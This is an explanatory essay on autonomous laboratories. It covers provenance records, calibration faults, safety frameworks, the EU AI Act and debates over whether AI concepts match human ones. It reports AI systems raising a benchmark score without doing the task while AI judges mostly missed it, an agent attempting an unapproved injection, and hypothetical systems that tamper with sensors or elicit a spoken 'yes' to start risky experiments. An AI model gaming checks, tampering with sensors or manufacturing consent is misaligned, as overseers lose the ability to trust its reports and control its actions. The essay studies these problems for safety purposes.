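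The first half is mostly wrong, as Pukelsheim argued in *Robustness of statistical gossip and the Antarctic ozone hole* (1990). NASA's software flagged readings below 180 units as suspect, but it didn't delete them. Bhartia, a scientist on the NASA team, describes what happened in *Role of satellite measurements in the discovery of stratospheric ozone depletion* (2009). In 1984 the team noticed a sudden increase in flagged readings over Antarctica in data from the previous October. They compared these readings with those from the ground station at the South Pole, which wrongly reported about 300 units, so the satellite appeared to be at fault. By the time the British paper came out, the team had worked out that the low readings were real and had submitted a summary to a conference.

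The flag worked about as well as a flag can, since it marked the readings as unusual and kept them for people to examine. The delay came partly from processing the data months after the satellite collected it, and partly from an independent standard that happened to be faulty.

Farman and his British colleagues were also cautious. They suspected their ageing instrument at first, and became more confident after a replacement also gave low readings. In *Nimbus 7 satellite measurements of the springtime Antarctic ozone decrease* (1986), Stolarski, Krueger and colleagues later used NASA satellite data to confirm the loss and show that it extended over most of the continent, which data from one station could not have shown.

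Counting flags would be a useful automatic check in a laboratory as well. If an instrument produced suspect readings at random 1% of the time, 1,000 readings from one region or one furnace should include about 10 of them, and only rarely more than 20. A count of 200 would show that something had changed, but not whether it was the world or the instrument. To find out, the laboratory would need a second instrument, and preferably a third in case the second is faulty.

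### Which errors need an independent standard

A system can correct an error by itself when the error makes it predict a different reading from the one it gets. If a system wrongly rates 900 °C as the best temperature for a powder, it will predict a high yield there and measure a low one. If a recipe succeeded by luck, the next attempt will probably go worse than predicted. Most of Silver and Sutton's examples involve errors of this kind. More experience helps correct them, as long as the system tries the relevant experiment and keeps the results that contradict its predictions.

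An offset in the instrument that defines success causes no such surprise, and neither does a structure missing from the software that reads the patterns, if a wrong structure fits well enough. To correct these faults, the system needs a source of information that doesn't share them, such as a certified sample, a method based on different physics, another laboratory or a careful search of old papers. The South Pole station shows that an independent standard can still be wrong, though its mistakes are less likely to match the system's own.

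A badly chosen objective is one of the errors that need an outside standard to correct. A laboratory can take any number of accurate strength readings without learning that an alloy releases toxic dust, so the standard has to be human judgement.

Systems could seek out standards themselves, but the models in the AISLE tests showed little ability to ask for calibration. Developers can schedule the checks instead, for example by placing a known sample on every tray, as Ginkgo did. Scheduled checks happen even when nobody suspects a problem.

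Somebody must still be able to understand a failed check. Da Silva and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, in which she argued that automation leaves people to handle only the rare, serious failures while taking away the practice they need to do so. They worry that young scientists in automated laboratories won't learn how an instrument behaves when something is slightly wrong. Palgrave and Schoop, two of A-Lab's critics, could find its mistakes because they already knew how to read a diffraction pattern. A laboratory that uses Neon to interpret all its patterns could maintain that skill by having its chemists read a random few before they see the model's answer.

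## Who can check where the data came from

Chemists would keep their skill by reading a few random patterns, but nearly all of a laboratory's data would go unread. People don't read most web text before training either, but text is easier to oversee because an auditor who suspects a problem has more ways to look for it.

### Checking text and checking spectra

If 1% of a training set is faulty, a random sample of 300 items has a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty item. If the items are web pages, any careful reader can check the sample in ten hours, at two minutes a page. Complicated X-ray scans can take an expert two hours each, or 600 hours for the sample, and the expert may still miss the fault, because a scan from an instrument with a small constant offset looks much like any other.

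An auditor who finds one bad web page can search for others with the same phrase, website or author, and write a rule to remove them. A bad scan has no phrase to search for. A gigabyte holds 50,000 scans if each contains 5,000 four-byte intensity values, but software can pick out the unusual ones. CosmicAI's *Exploring how interactive tools can help astronomers identify potentially incorrect labels* describes work of this kind on large collections of radio-telescope data. This method misses a fault that affects every reading in the same way, because no scan stands out from the rest.

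Instrument data could be easier to trace than web text, provided that somebody designs the records before the data start to arrive. An instrument can stamp every file with the time, the settings and the sample number, and a laboratory can keep the sample. Many web pages, by contrast, are anonymous or copied, and nobody can rerun the events they describe.

Staff at Periodic Labs fell behind the output of its first small laboratory. Liam Fedus called this an unexpected intelligence bottleneck in an October 2026 podcast, 机器之心 reports. Periodic Labs builds AI to relieve this bottleneck, so it has a commercial interest in the diagnosis, but the account is plausible given how long a single difficult pattern takes to read.

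When the model Neon reads the patterns, the delay disappears, but people more often check the model's interpretation than the measurement itself. Da Silva and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people tend to trust a machine's recommendation too much, even when their own judgement might be better. Checking is also becoming a bottleneck outside physical laboratories. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies how to validate the large number of AI-generated ideas to come as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

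### What a record of one reading should hold

Fedus's team cares most about context, which includes the hypothesis, how the experiment ran and what resulted. Fedus gives the example of a physics simulation from 20 years ago. The file alone would be almost useless, because nobody could tell what it was for or whether the result counted as a success. Collecting this context is inconvenient. Periodic first had its scientists wear GoPro cameras around the laboratory, which they disliked, and then switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

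Liu and colleagues logged a University of Toronto campaign in enough detail to show what a full record would look like. The campaign compared ways of turning a simple chemical into a dye, using 24 small reactions and four controls in 28 wells of a plastic plate. Well E4 produced the most dye, and the table shows a record for its reading. The layout is illustrative, but the details come from the campaign.

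| Entry | What it would hold for well E4 | An error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | That one of six oxidants, at one of four doses, makes the most dye | Somebody uses the result to answer a different question |
| Protocol | The volumes of each ingredient, 16 hours of shaking, then filtering by hand | A wrong volume or a missing step |
| Instrument | The machine, its parts and the approved method | A run with the wrong settings |
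| Calibration chain | Known amounts of the pure dye, measured on the same machine | A faulty standard |
| Raw file | The full signal, before any software picks out peaks | A sample that never reached the machine |
| Processing | The size of the dye's peak divided by that of a reference chemical | Software that discards small peaks |
| Choice | The AI model (Claude Opus 5), the limit on injections and the researcher's approval | Gaps caused by how the model searched |

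A calibration chain is a series of comparisons in which each standard takes its value from a better one, ideally ending at a national or international standard. The Toronto chain is short because it ends with dye that the group made itself. That is good enough for ranking oxidants on one plate, but it is weaker support for a yield used to train another laboratory's model.

The last entry matters because which readings exist, and the order in which they arrive, depend on a limit that a person set as well as on the model. Liu and colleagues later replayed the campaign with stored results and various limits on injections. Under tight limits, the agent usually measured E4 at about its seventh injection. In the one replay that allowed all 28 injections, it worked through the plate in order and reached E4 at the 21st. An auditor who sees only the readings can't tell whether a reaction is missing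 because it was unpromising or because the budget ran out.

A record also needs to show who has checked it. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a system for published science that stores each raw record unchanged, with its source and retrieval time. The system then labels every claim drawn from the record as annotated by a human expert, extracted by a model and matched to an expert's version, or extracted by a model alone. A laboratory could label its readings the same way.

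Corrections should add to the record and leave the old entry in place. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes recording a claim, its evidence and the result of any check as separate entries, so a later system can reject the claim without changing earlier entries. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) points out that a missing record makes a claim unverifiable but doesn't show that it is wrong. A laboratory could reasonably leave readings with missing records out of training data until somebody repeats them.

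### Following one reading into a training set

Each reaction well in the Toronto campaign held enough of the starting chemical to make at most 1 micromole of dye. The group also added a fixed amount of a reference chemical to every well. The amount of dye is then

amount = (dye peak ÷ reference peak) ÷ k

where k is the ratio that one micromole of pure dye produces. For E4 this came to about 0.3 micromoles, a yield of 30%.

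The reference chemical automatically corrects for changes in concentration when a sample is filtered by hand. If filtering halves the concentration, both peaks shrink by half and their ratio stays the same. The reference chemical also helps reveal failed transfers. Wells B2 and C4 had no reference peak, so the agent flagged them as samples that had probably never been transferred properly. Anyone who opened the raw files could confirm that the peaks were missing.

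A faulty standard is harder to notice. When Liu and colleagues prepared their calibration samples, the first batch at the strongest level read low compared with the standards on the plate and with an earlier series. They remade that level and got the expected reading. Suppose they had missed the problem and calibrated with a single vial labelled 1 micromole that held only 0.8. Then k would be 20% too low and every yield 25% too high, with E4's coming out as 37.5%. The ranking of oxidants would still be right, so a chemist who wanted only the best one would have no reason to look further. But a model trained on the yields would learn the inflated values.

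The record also lets staff correct this error. If 300 of a laboratory's 1,000 readings used the bad vial, and the record lists the calibration used for each, the staff can multiply those 300 by 0.8 and keep the other 700 as they are. Without that information, they have to discard all 1,000 or train on a mixture of right and wrong values. If training has already happened, the record also shows which version of the model was trained on the bad readings.

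Software can introduce errors after the measurement. The instrument maker's program reported no dye in nine wells where the agent's analysis had found small peaks, because the program ignored peaks smaller than about 8% of E4's peak. A model trained on the program's output would learn nine false zeros, though anyone with the raw files could correct them. In the wells with the weakest signals, an impurity overlapped with the dye, so the agent reported those values as upper limits. If that label is dropped before the data reaches the training set, a value of "at most 1%" will appear there as "1%".

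Some errors wouldn't show up even in a complete record. The group didn't measure the strength of the hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, that it used in eight of the wells. If the solution weakened in storage, those reactions received a smaller dose than the protocol states. A good record can show that nobody measured the strength, but finding it would require a new measurement. People also pipetted the ingredients by hand, and if somebody swapped two wells, the record would still describe the plate as planned.

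### What three recent designs protect

In Liu and colleagues' design, published in November 2026, the agent can't command the analyser directly. It submits a request, and ordinary software checks whether the researcher has switched on agent execution, whether the sample and method are on the approved list, whether any injections remain, and whether the machine is free. During the campaign the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests. Six were repeats of an identical call or attempts to measure a well already in the queue, and one was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had given permission.

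These checks mainly protect the equipment and the budget. They don't assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous or a reading is accurate. But the system keeps the raw files, the agent's tool calls and a ledger of every well, which help an auditor check the data.

People caused the biggest gap in the record. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so when the researcher raised the injection limit, the change entered the campaign record without going through the approval step. The new limit was harmless, but anyone with the same access could have changed a limit that mattered. Liu and colleagues list a single log of sample preparation, instrument use, agent choices and human interventions as future work. They did not test the emergency stop during the campaign.

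*Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a framework from February, goes further in protecting equipment. Before a command runs, the system locks the machines involved, simulates the whole operation and tests the simulation against safety limits. Afterwards it confirms that the machines reached the intended state. A separate controller changes any unsafe command by the smallest amount that makes it safe. For a furnace, its rule could be

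heating rate ≤ γ × (temperature limit − current temperature)

If the limit is 1,000 °C and γ is 0.1 per minute, a furnace at 900 °C may heat by at most 10 degrees a minute. A model's command to heat it by 15 degrees a minute is reduced to 10. At 990 °C the maximum falls to 1 degree a minute, so the furnace approaches its limit more and more slowly and never crosses it.

The guarantee holds only if the thermometer is accurate. If it reads 40 degrees low, a furnace that has already reached 1,000 °C appears to be at 960, and the rule still allows 4 degrees a minute. Protecting the equipment therefore requires some of the same calibration as protecting the data.

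*Safe-SDL* also requires signed logs that nobody can alter, which would help show where a reading came from. But an unaltered log can still contain a mistake. The paper describes an automated synthesis that made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as its target. The mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish them, so the system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. Every command could have passed the equipment checks. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance as a second method, because it distinguishes molecules by their structure.

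The evidence for *Safe-SDL* as a whole is thin. Zhang and colleagues cite benchmarks in which language models often fail to recognize laboratory hazards, which shows that some protection is needed but not that theirs works. The rest of their evidence is case studies of existing systems, including UniLabOS, which two of them helped build. In one case, a model proposed adding a catalyst all at once, and a simulation predicted that the temperature would rise rapidly to 300 °C. The software rejected the plan, and the model then proposed adding it over 30 minutes.

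Google's chain-of-evidence framework covers the other end of the process, the papers that AI systems write. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) requires every claim to be traceable to a source through recorded steps. For example, a number must trace back to a line in an experimental log, and a description of a method must match the code that ran. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) presented the work to a wider audience in July.

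Google tested the framework on 75 papers that five AI systems wrote about problems in computing, such as how to share work among processors. In the worst system's papers, 21% of the references didn't exist. All 337 references in the papers by Google's own system existed, and all 12 scores that the audit could check were reproducible. A program extracted 639 numerical claims from the Google system's papers and matched 627 of them to the log, to within 5%. Most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as a processor's memory size that the program wrongly counted as a result.

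The source of an error can also be a human mistake. One system cited the same non-existent title in three papers, and the auditors traced the title to a reading list that the system's developers had compiled by hand.

But the audit missed at least one violation. Three of the systems, including Google's, independently found the same way to raise a score without doing the task as intended. Five AI judges examined each solution, and a violation counted only if a majority flagged it. Only one judge flagged Google's solution, so the official result for Google's system was no violations in 15 papers.

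For a laboratory, the chain protects what people and later models read about an experiment, but not the readings themselves, because it ends at the log. If a bad vial causes a false reading of 37.5% and both the log and the paper report 37.5%, the check passes. Meng and colleagues write that physical experiments would need their own checks, which they have not yet built or tested. A laboratory could combine the designs by linking each log entry to a calibration and a raw file, but none of the three has shown this working from sample to training set.

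### When a system measures what a filter removed

Filtering training data works as a safeguard only if people control what a model learns from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology before training and compared the resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models with an unfiltered one. The filtered models kept their other abilities and resisted as much as 300 million tokens of further training on the kind of text that had been removed. This makes filtering attractive for models whose weights anyone can download, because a user can often undo a refusal learned in post-training with far less effort.

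This kind of filter works on documents that exist before training. A system connected to a laboratory can later produce results that nobody has written down, and those results may restore knowledge that the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt. Laboratory results can enter a prompt in the same way, without more training.

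A filter that searches for words can't easily detect a hazardous result in instrument data. A web page about a dangerous substance usually names it or discusses what it does, but a file of measurements may hold only sample numbers and signal strengths. The hazard may become apparent only when a model combines many ordinary results.

How much this matters depends on the laboratory. One that tests alloys or dyes is unlikely to rediscover much of what a biology filter removed. Le Cong of Stanford University told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that the risk of AI causing physical harm on its own is relatively low, because it would still need a human accomplice to manufacture and release anything. This is reassuring about accidents and runaway systems, but less reassuring about malicious customers, because the customer would be the accomplice.

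Filtering is still worth doing because it keeps knowledge from the many users who have no laboratory. For systems that do have one, some of the protection has to come from controlling what goes into and out of the laboratory. Operators can restrict which materials and types of experiment a system may request, as Ginkgo did when it gave GPT-5 a list of permitted reagents. They can also withhold results in sensitive fields until a specialist has reviewed them, and limit access to any model trained on those results.

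Provenance records would make such a review practical. A reviewer can search the records for a material, a protocol or a stated purpose and exclude the readings attached to it, but can't search spectra for a dangerous phrase. This only works for hazards that somebody anticipated. Apparently harmless experiments could still produce dangerous results, so the review would have to cover unexpected results too. Each review also delays the next experiment, so a company that competes on speed has a reason to keep the list of sensitive fields short.

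### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal duties on training data, with the strictest in Article 10. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems must document how they collected their data, where the data came from, how they cleaned and labelled them, and what they assume the data measure. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. These duties aren't limited to text, so they also cover sensor readings, and several entries in the record for well E4 would help a company to comply. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. A laboratory that trains each model on the readings of the last one has a similar problem.

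Few self-driving laboratories will have to meet these duties. The high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and safety components of certain regulated products. It doesn't cover choosing the next furnace temperature, though it might cover software that stops a robot arm from hitting someone. The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. If a laboratory's model later becomes part of a medical device, the duties can apply, and by then the laboratory may be unable to reconstruct records it didn't keep.

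Article 10 was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

A separate duty applies to general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. Suppliers of new models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, using a template from the Commission, and suppliers of older models have until August 2027 to do so. The Commission gained the power to enforce this duty in August 2026. The summary covers every stage of training, including post-training on laboratory results. It doesn't cover data that a model reads while in use, unless the model is also trained on them.

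The template has headings for public datasets, private datasets, web pages, user data, synthetic data and other sources. A reading that a company takes with its own spectrometer fits best under "other", where a general description is enough. If one model's interpretation of that reading is used to train another model, it arguably belongs under synthetic data, where the company has to give some information about the model that produced it. The template requires far more detail about web data, and large companies must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by volume. That emphasis makes sense because the template is meant largely to help copyright holders, but it doesn't require any information about calibration or who chose the experiments.

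This duty will also not apply to many laboratory models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose only if it can generate language, images or video, so a model trained only on spectra would normally not qualify. A company that adapts somebody else's language model has to provide a summary only if its own training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

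The United States and the United Kingdom have older rules that cover parts of the record, but neither appears to have a binding standard written for autonomous laboratories. The US Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records (Part 11) requires time-stamped logs that show who changed a record and keep the earlier entry visible. The UK medicines regulator gives similar guidance on raw data and audit trails. Accredited testing laboratories in both countries follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which requires a documented chain of calibrations. But these rules apply mainly to medicines and accredited tests, and predate AI agents that choose experiments. Cong told GEN that it is still unclear how companies should preserve and report an AI system's role in an experiment when they apply to regulators.

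Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which is building several self-driving laboratories for the US Department of Energy, says its data governance safeguards are still in development. Public funders could set requirements faster than legislators. For example, the department is the customer for Ginkgo's 97-robot laboratory and could make a complete record for every reading a condition of the contract before the laboratory opens.

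## Whether people can understand what the system has learned

People could have a record of every reading an AI system took and still not know what it had learned from them. A model trained on a million X-ray patterns might sort crystals by a property that no chemist has named. Its reasoning would then be hard to follow, and if it had goals, people might not be able to put them into words. Silver and Sutton concede that moving away from human data may make systems harder to interpret. How much harder depends largely on whether different learners form similar concepts because they learn from the same world.

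### Why different learners might share concepts

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that most human concepts summarize the information about a piece of the world that matters far away from it, and that a wide range of minds and machines arrive at roughly the same summaries. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. Someone catching an apple, for example, needs to know its position and speed, not where each atom is. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), an essay that accepts part of this view, estimates that an atom-by-atom description would take about 10²⁵ numbers. Any learner with limited memory therefore gains a great deal by treating the apple as one object.

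Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, also point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings before they hear it. The paper then works out when one learner's concept is certain to translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about a gas at a steady temperature but describe it differently. Divide the gas into two halves, with states X₁ and X₂. Alice's concept of temperature, T, meets two conditions:

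T = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

P(X₁, X₂ | T) = P(X₁ | T) × P(X₂ | T)

The first line means that Alice can work out the temperature from either half alone. The second means that once she knows the temperature, she learns nothing more about one half by examining the other. The position of a single molecule fails the first condition, because she can work it out only from the half that contains the molecule.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's description must then determine Alice's concept, as long as it accounts for everything the two halves have in common. The two halves share a temperature, so Bob's description has to determine it. Only this kind of concept comes with this guarantee, and the result still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met.

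If Bob tracks every molecule, the temperature follows from his description and the guarantee holds, even if he never calculates the temperature and Alice never finds the formula. It is also much less clear that a concept such as fairness would meet the two conditions.

### A system that predicts people through physics

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth's best guess is that Eliezer Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to think in concepts alien to people. If it did, Wentworth would find a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable, because people couldn't reliably give such a system instructions or read its thoughts. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about AI's concepts at 10 to 20%.

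In the comments, Wentworth plays devil's advocate by describing an AI system that models the whole world as quantum fields. It represents people as patterns in the fields and predicts what they will do, but no step in its calculations uses an idea such as "intention". To pass an exam, it could work out which marks on the paper would lead the grader to award full points, without considering what the questions mean.

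Suppose a laboratory wants a system to run risky experiments only when a technician agrees. It trains the system on 1,000 past cases, in which the technician either understood the plan and said "yes" or refused. A system with a concept of agreement could learn the intended rule. A system that predicts air pressure at the microphone could instead learn to start the experiment after the sound of "yes". Both rules give the same result in all 1,000 cases, so training can't distinguish between them. Later, the second system could ask whether the technician would like a coffee, detect the "yes" and start the experiment. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", by Christiano and colleagues, describes a problem of the same form.

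One commenter objected that a system this capable could easily predict whether a person would call something agreement, so it could do the translating itself. Wentworth replied that the system's notion of what people would "accept" might still differ from people's own in situations unlike its training. The commenter is right that the system could translate, but something must also make it act on the translation, and the 1,000 cases don't do that.

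A real system couldn't simulate a laboratory at the level of quantum fields, because the calculation would be far too large. Another commenter raised the more realistic worry that a system would need different concepts from people's to predict the world much better than they do. But a third commenter noted that a system whose concepts had nothing in common with human ones couldn't learn from books or equations, and would have to rediscover science through slow experiments. That would be a serious handicap for a model trained on instrument readings alone. A language model that later trains on laboratory results starts with human concepts, though it may add others.

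### When a system replaces the concepts in its goal

If programmers define a goal in terms of an agent's model of the world, the goal can lose its meaning when the agent learns a better model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things that a model of the world contains. In one example, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its goal defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all.

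De Blanc's proposal is to translate each state in the new model back into the old one and score it there:

new U(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) × old U(s′)

Here U is the score a state gets under the goal, and φ(s′ | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state s′. A program chooses φ and a translation in the other direction so that, after translation, the two models' predictions of sensor readings and of the results of each action match as closely as possible.

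De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see when it is at either end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The table gives the best translation from ten runs of the program, with an invented second goal in the last column.

| New location | Matching old location | Score if the goal is the right-hand end | Score if the goal is the second location from the left |
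|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over unchanged, partly because the agent can see the end of the corridor. The second goal becomes blurred, because the middle of the new corridor half counts as the old second location. De Blanc presents the method as a starting point and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also doesn't consider why people wanted the goal.

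When a system's discoveries make an instruction ambiguous, the reason people gave the instruction often determines how to interpret it. Suppose a laboratory tells a system to make as much of an ordered crystal as possible, and the system discovers that crystals can be partly ordered. Whether a 90% ordered crystal counts depends on what the chemists need it for, and they can answer if the system asks. They would find it much harder to say what should count as agreement in a model of the world that contains only fields and no people.

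Programmers can avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same whatever theory the agent adopts. But De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the agent may tamper with the readings.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it provides some evidence about how much a machine's concepts differ from human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that the network's internal activity still contained many human chess concepts.

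Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack. AlphaZero plans by exploring possible continuations of a game. The researchers compared the network's activity along the line of play it chose, z⁺, with its activity along worse lines, z⁻. They then searched for a simple direction v in that activity, with as few non-zero weights as possible, such that

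v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. A direction like this represents something that the chosen plan had more of than the alternatives. A reversed version of the rule finds things that the plan avoided.

Many of the directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues kept only those that an earlier version of AlphaZero had not yet learned but could learn from examples. This removed 97.6% of the directions. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games didn't consistently account for them better than human games did. Fewer than 2% of the original directions passed both tests.

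Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023 version) names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied the continuations AlphaZero preferred, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together, they chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

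Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the first round may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. A comparison group of players who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to rule this out. The researchers did make a similar comparison with the AI student, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of the concept.

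The grandmasters never saw a name for any concept, and the researchers could describe the ideas only roughly. In one puzzle, White uses a bishop to provoke a small pawn move, which later lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. People can evidently learn an idea like this from examples before anyone has a word for it.

Some of AlphaZero's play was strange because its training gave it no reason to win quickly. It sometimes chose a slow plan where a person would have simplified the game to save time and energy. It also gave less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity. A laboratory system could similarly plan a year of tiny experiments if nothing in its reward reflects the chemists' time.

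The study is less informative about how much of AlphaZero people could understand in total. Schut and colleagues chose the concepts because they were teachable, and each player studied only three or four, despite being among the best in the world. The players also already knew that AlphaZero's aim was to win at chess. Overseers of a laboratory agent might have to work out its aim as well as its methods.

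Language models are easier to understand because they write out much of their reasoning. As of 2026, though, researchers don't know how readable that text remains under heavy reinforcement learning, which can reward a result whether or not people can follow the steps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for describing a model's internal activity in ordinary language. These descriptions could help, but they may work least well for concepts that have no name.

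### How far models of matter agree

If Wentworth is right, models that different groups train separately should organize the same things in similar ways. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 59 models. Some of them took in molecules as strings of letters and others as atoms in three-dimensional space. The 59 also included protein models and a few general language models.

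Each model turns a molecule into a list of numbers, and the lists from two models can't be compared directly. The main measure therefore compares which molecules are neighbours in each model. If the molecules closest to ethanol in one model are also the closest in another, the two models organize that part of chemistry in a similar way.

The string models and the three-dimensional models agreed more than the best pairs of language and vision models had in earlier research. Language models given molecules as strings agreed with the three-dimensional models about as well as specialized string models did. Among models of materials, those that predicted energies more accurately tended to be more similar to the best model. These results fit the natural abstraction hypothesis.

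Other results fit it less well. On familiar materials, models trained on the same data but with different designs resembled each other more than models with the same design trained on different data. On large molecules unlike those in their training data, almost all the materials models performed poorly but represented the molecules in much the same way. They were missing the same information, so agreement between models can be a sign of a shared gap in what they have learned.

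The materials models also learned from simulated energies rather than instrument data. Many of the simulations used related approximations, which could explain some of the similarity. A stronger test would compare models trained on different kinds of measurement, such as X-ray and neutron patterns from the same crystals.

*An Ontology of Representations*, an essay critical of Wentworth's hypothesis, argues that such models converge on the world as human instruments measure it rather than on the world as it is. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera. Only the first might form a concept of blue.

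Physicists designed the diffractometer around their own theory of crystals, so its readings already reflect human ideas. This is a good objection to the claim that every learner will discover the same concepts, but it is fairly good news for people who want to understand a laboratory's model. That advantage would shrink if AI systems began to design their own sensors.

### From molecules to human values

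Convergence in what systems learn about molecules is weak evidence that they will also converge in what they learn about values. A molecule's energy doesn't depend on who measures it, whereas agreement, fairness and a good life depend on facts about people.

Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in reply to Wentworth's essay. He wouldn't be surprised to find a recognizable concept of electrons inside an advanced AI system. He expects its concepts about actions to differ more from human ones, and concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings to differ most. "Easy to understand" is one example of this last kind, because a machine may have nothing like human effort. He also includes human values and the willingness to accept correction in this group.

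Wentworth answered about a year and a half later in the essay's discussion. He agreed that an AI system wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking the way a person does, but he thought the human version might still be a natural concept for any system that has to predict people. Another commenter made the same argument about values, saying that people behave enough as if they have goals that representing those goals makes people much easier to predict.

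If that is right, a system would gain from a concept of what people want only if its readings include people. Silver and Sutton's fitness assistant would gain from one because it receives its user's heart rate, sleep data and complaints, while a model trained only on spectra would not. Even if the assistant learned the concept, that would not make it try to give the user what they want.

A system's concept can also match the human one in ordinary cases and differ in others. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares this to evolution. Sharks and dolphins developed similar shapes because both swim fast, but the shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which have none, look quite different. The essay suggests that an AI system's idea of goodness might similarly depend on its training, and might diverge from the human idea when the system optimizes hard for it.

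Image classifiers already have this problem. An essay by Carlsmith gives the example of a gorilla labelled a school bus. It also describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions. The changes needed to fool these classifiers also made sense to people, such as adding a dark outline to a cloud so that it looked like a snowy mountain.

Developers can sometimes bring a machine's concept closer to the human one if they notice the difference. Anybody can see that a gorilla isn't a school bus, but it could take much longer to discover that a system's concept of agreement differs from the technician's, because both concepts would lead to the same answer on most working days.
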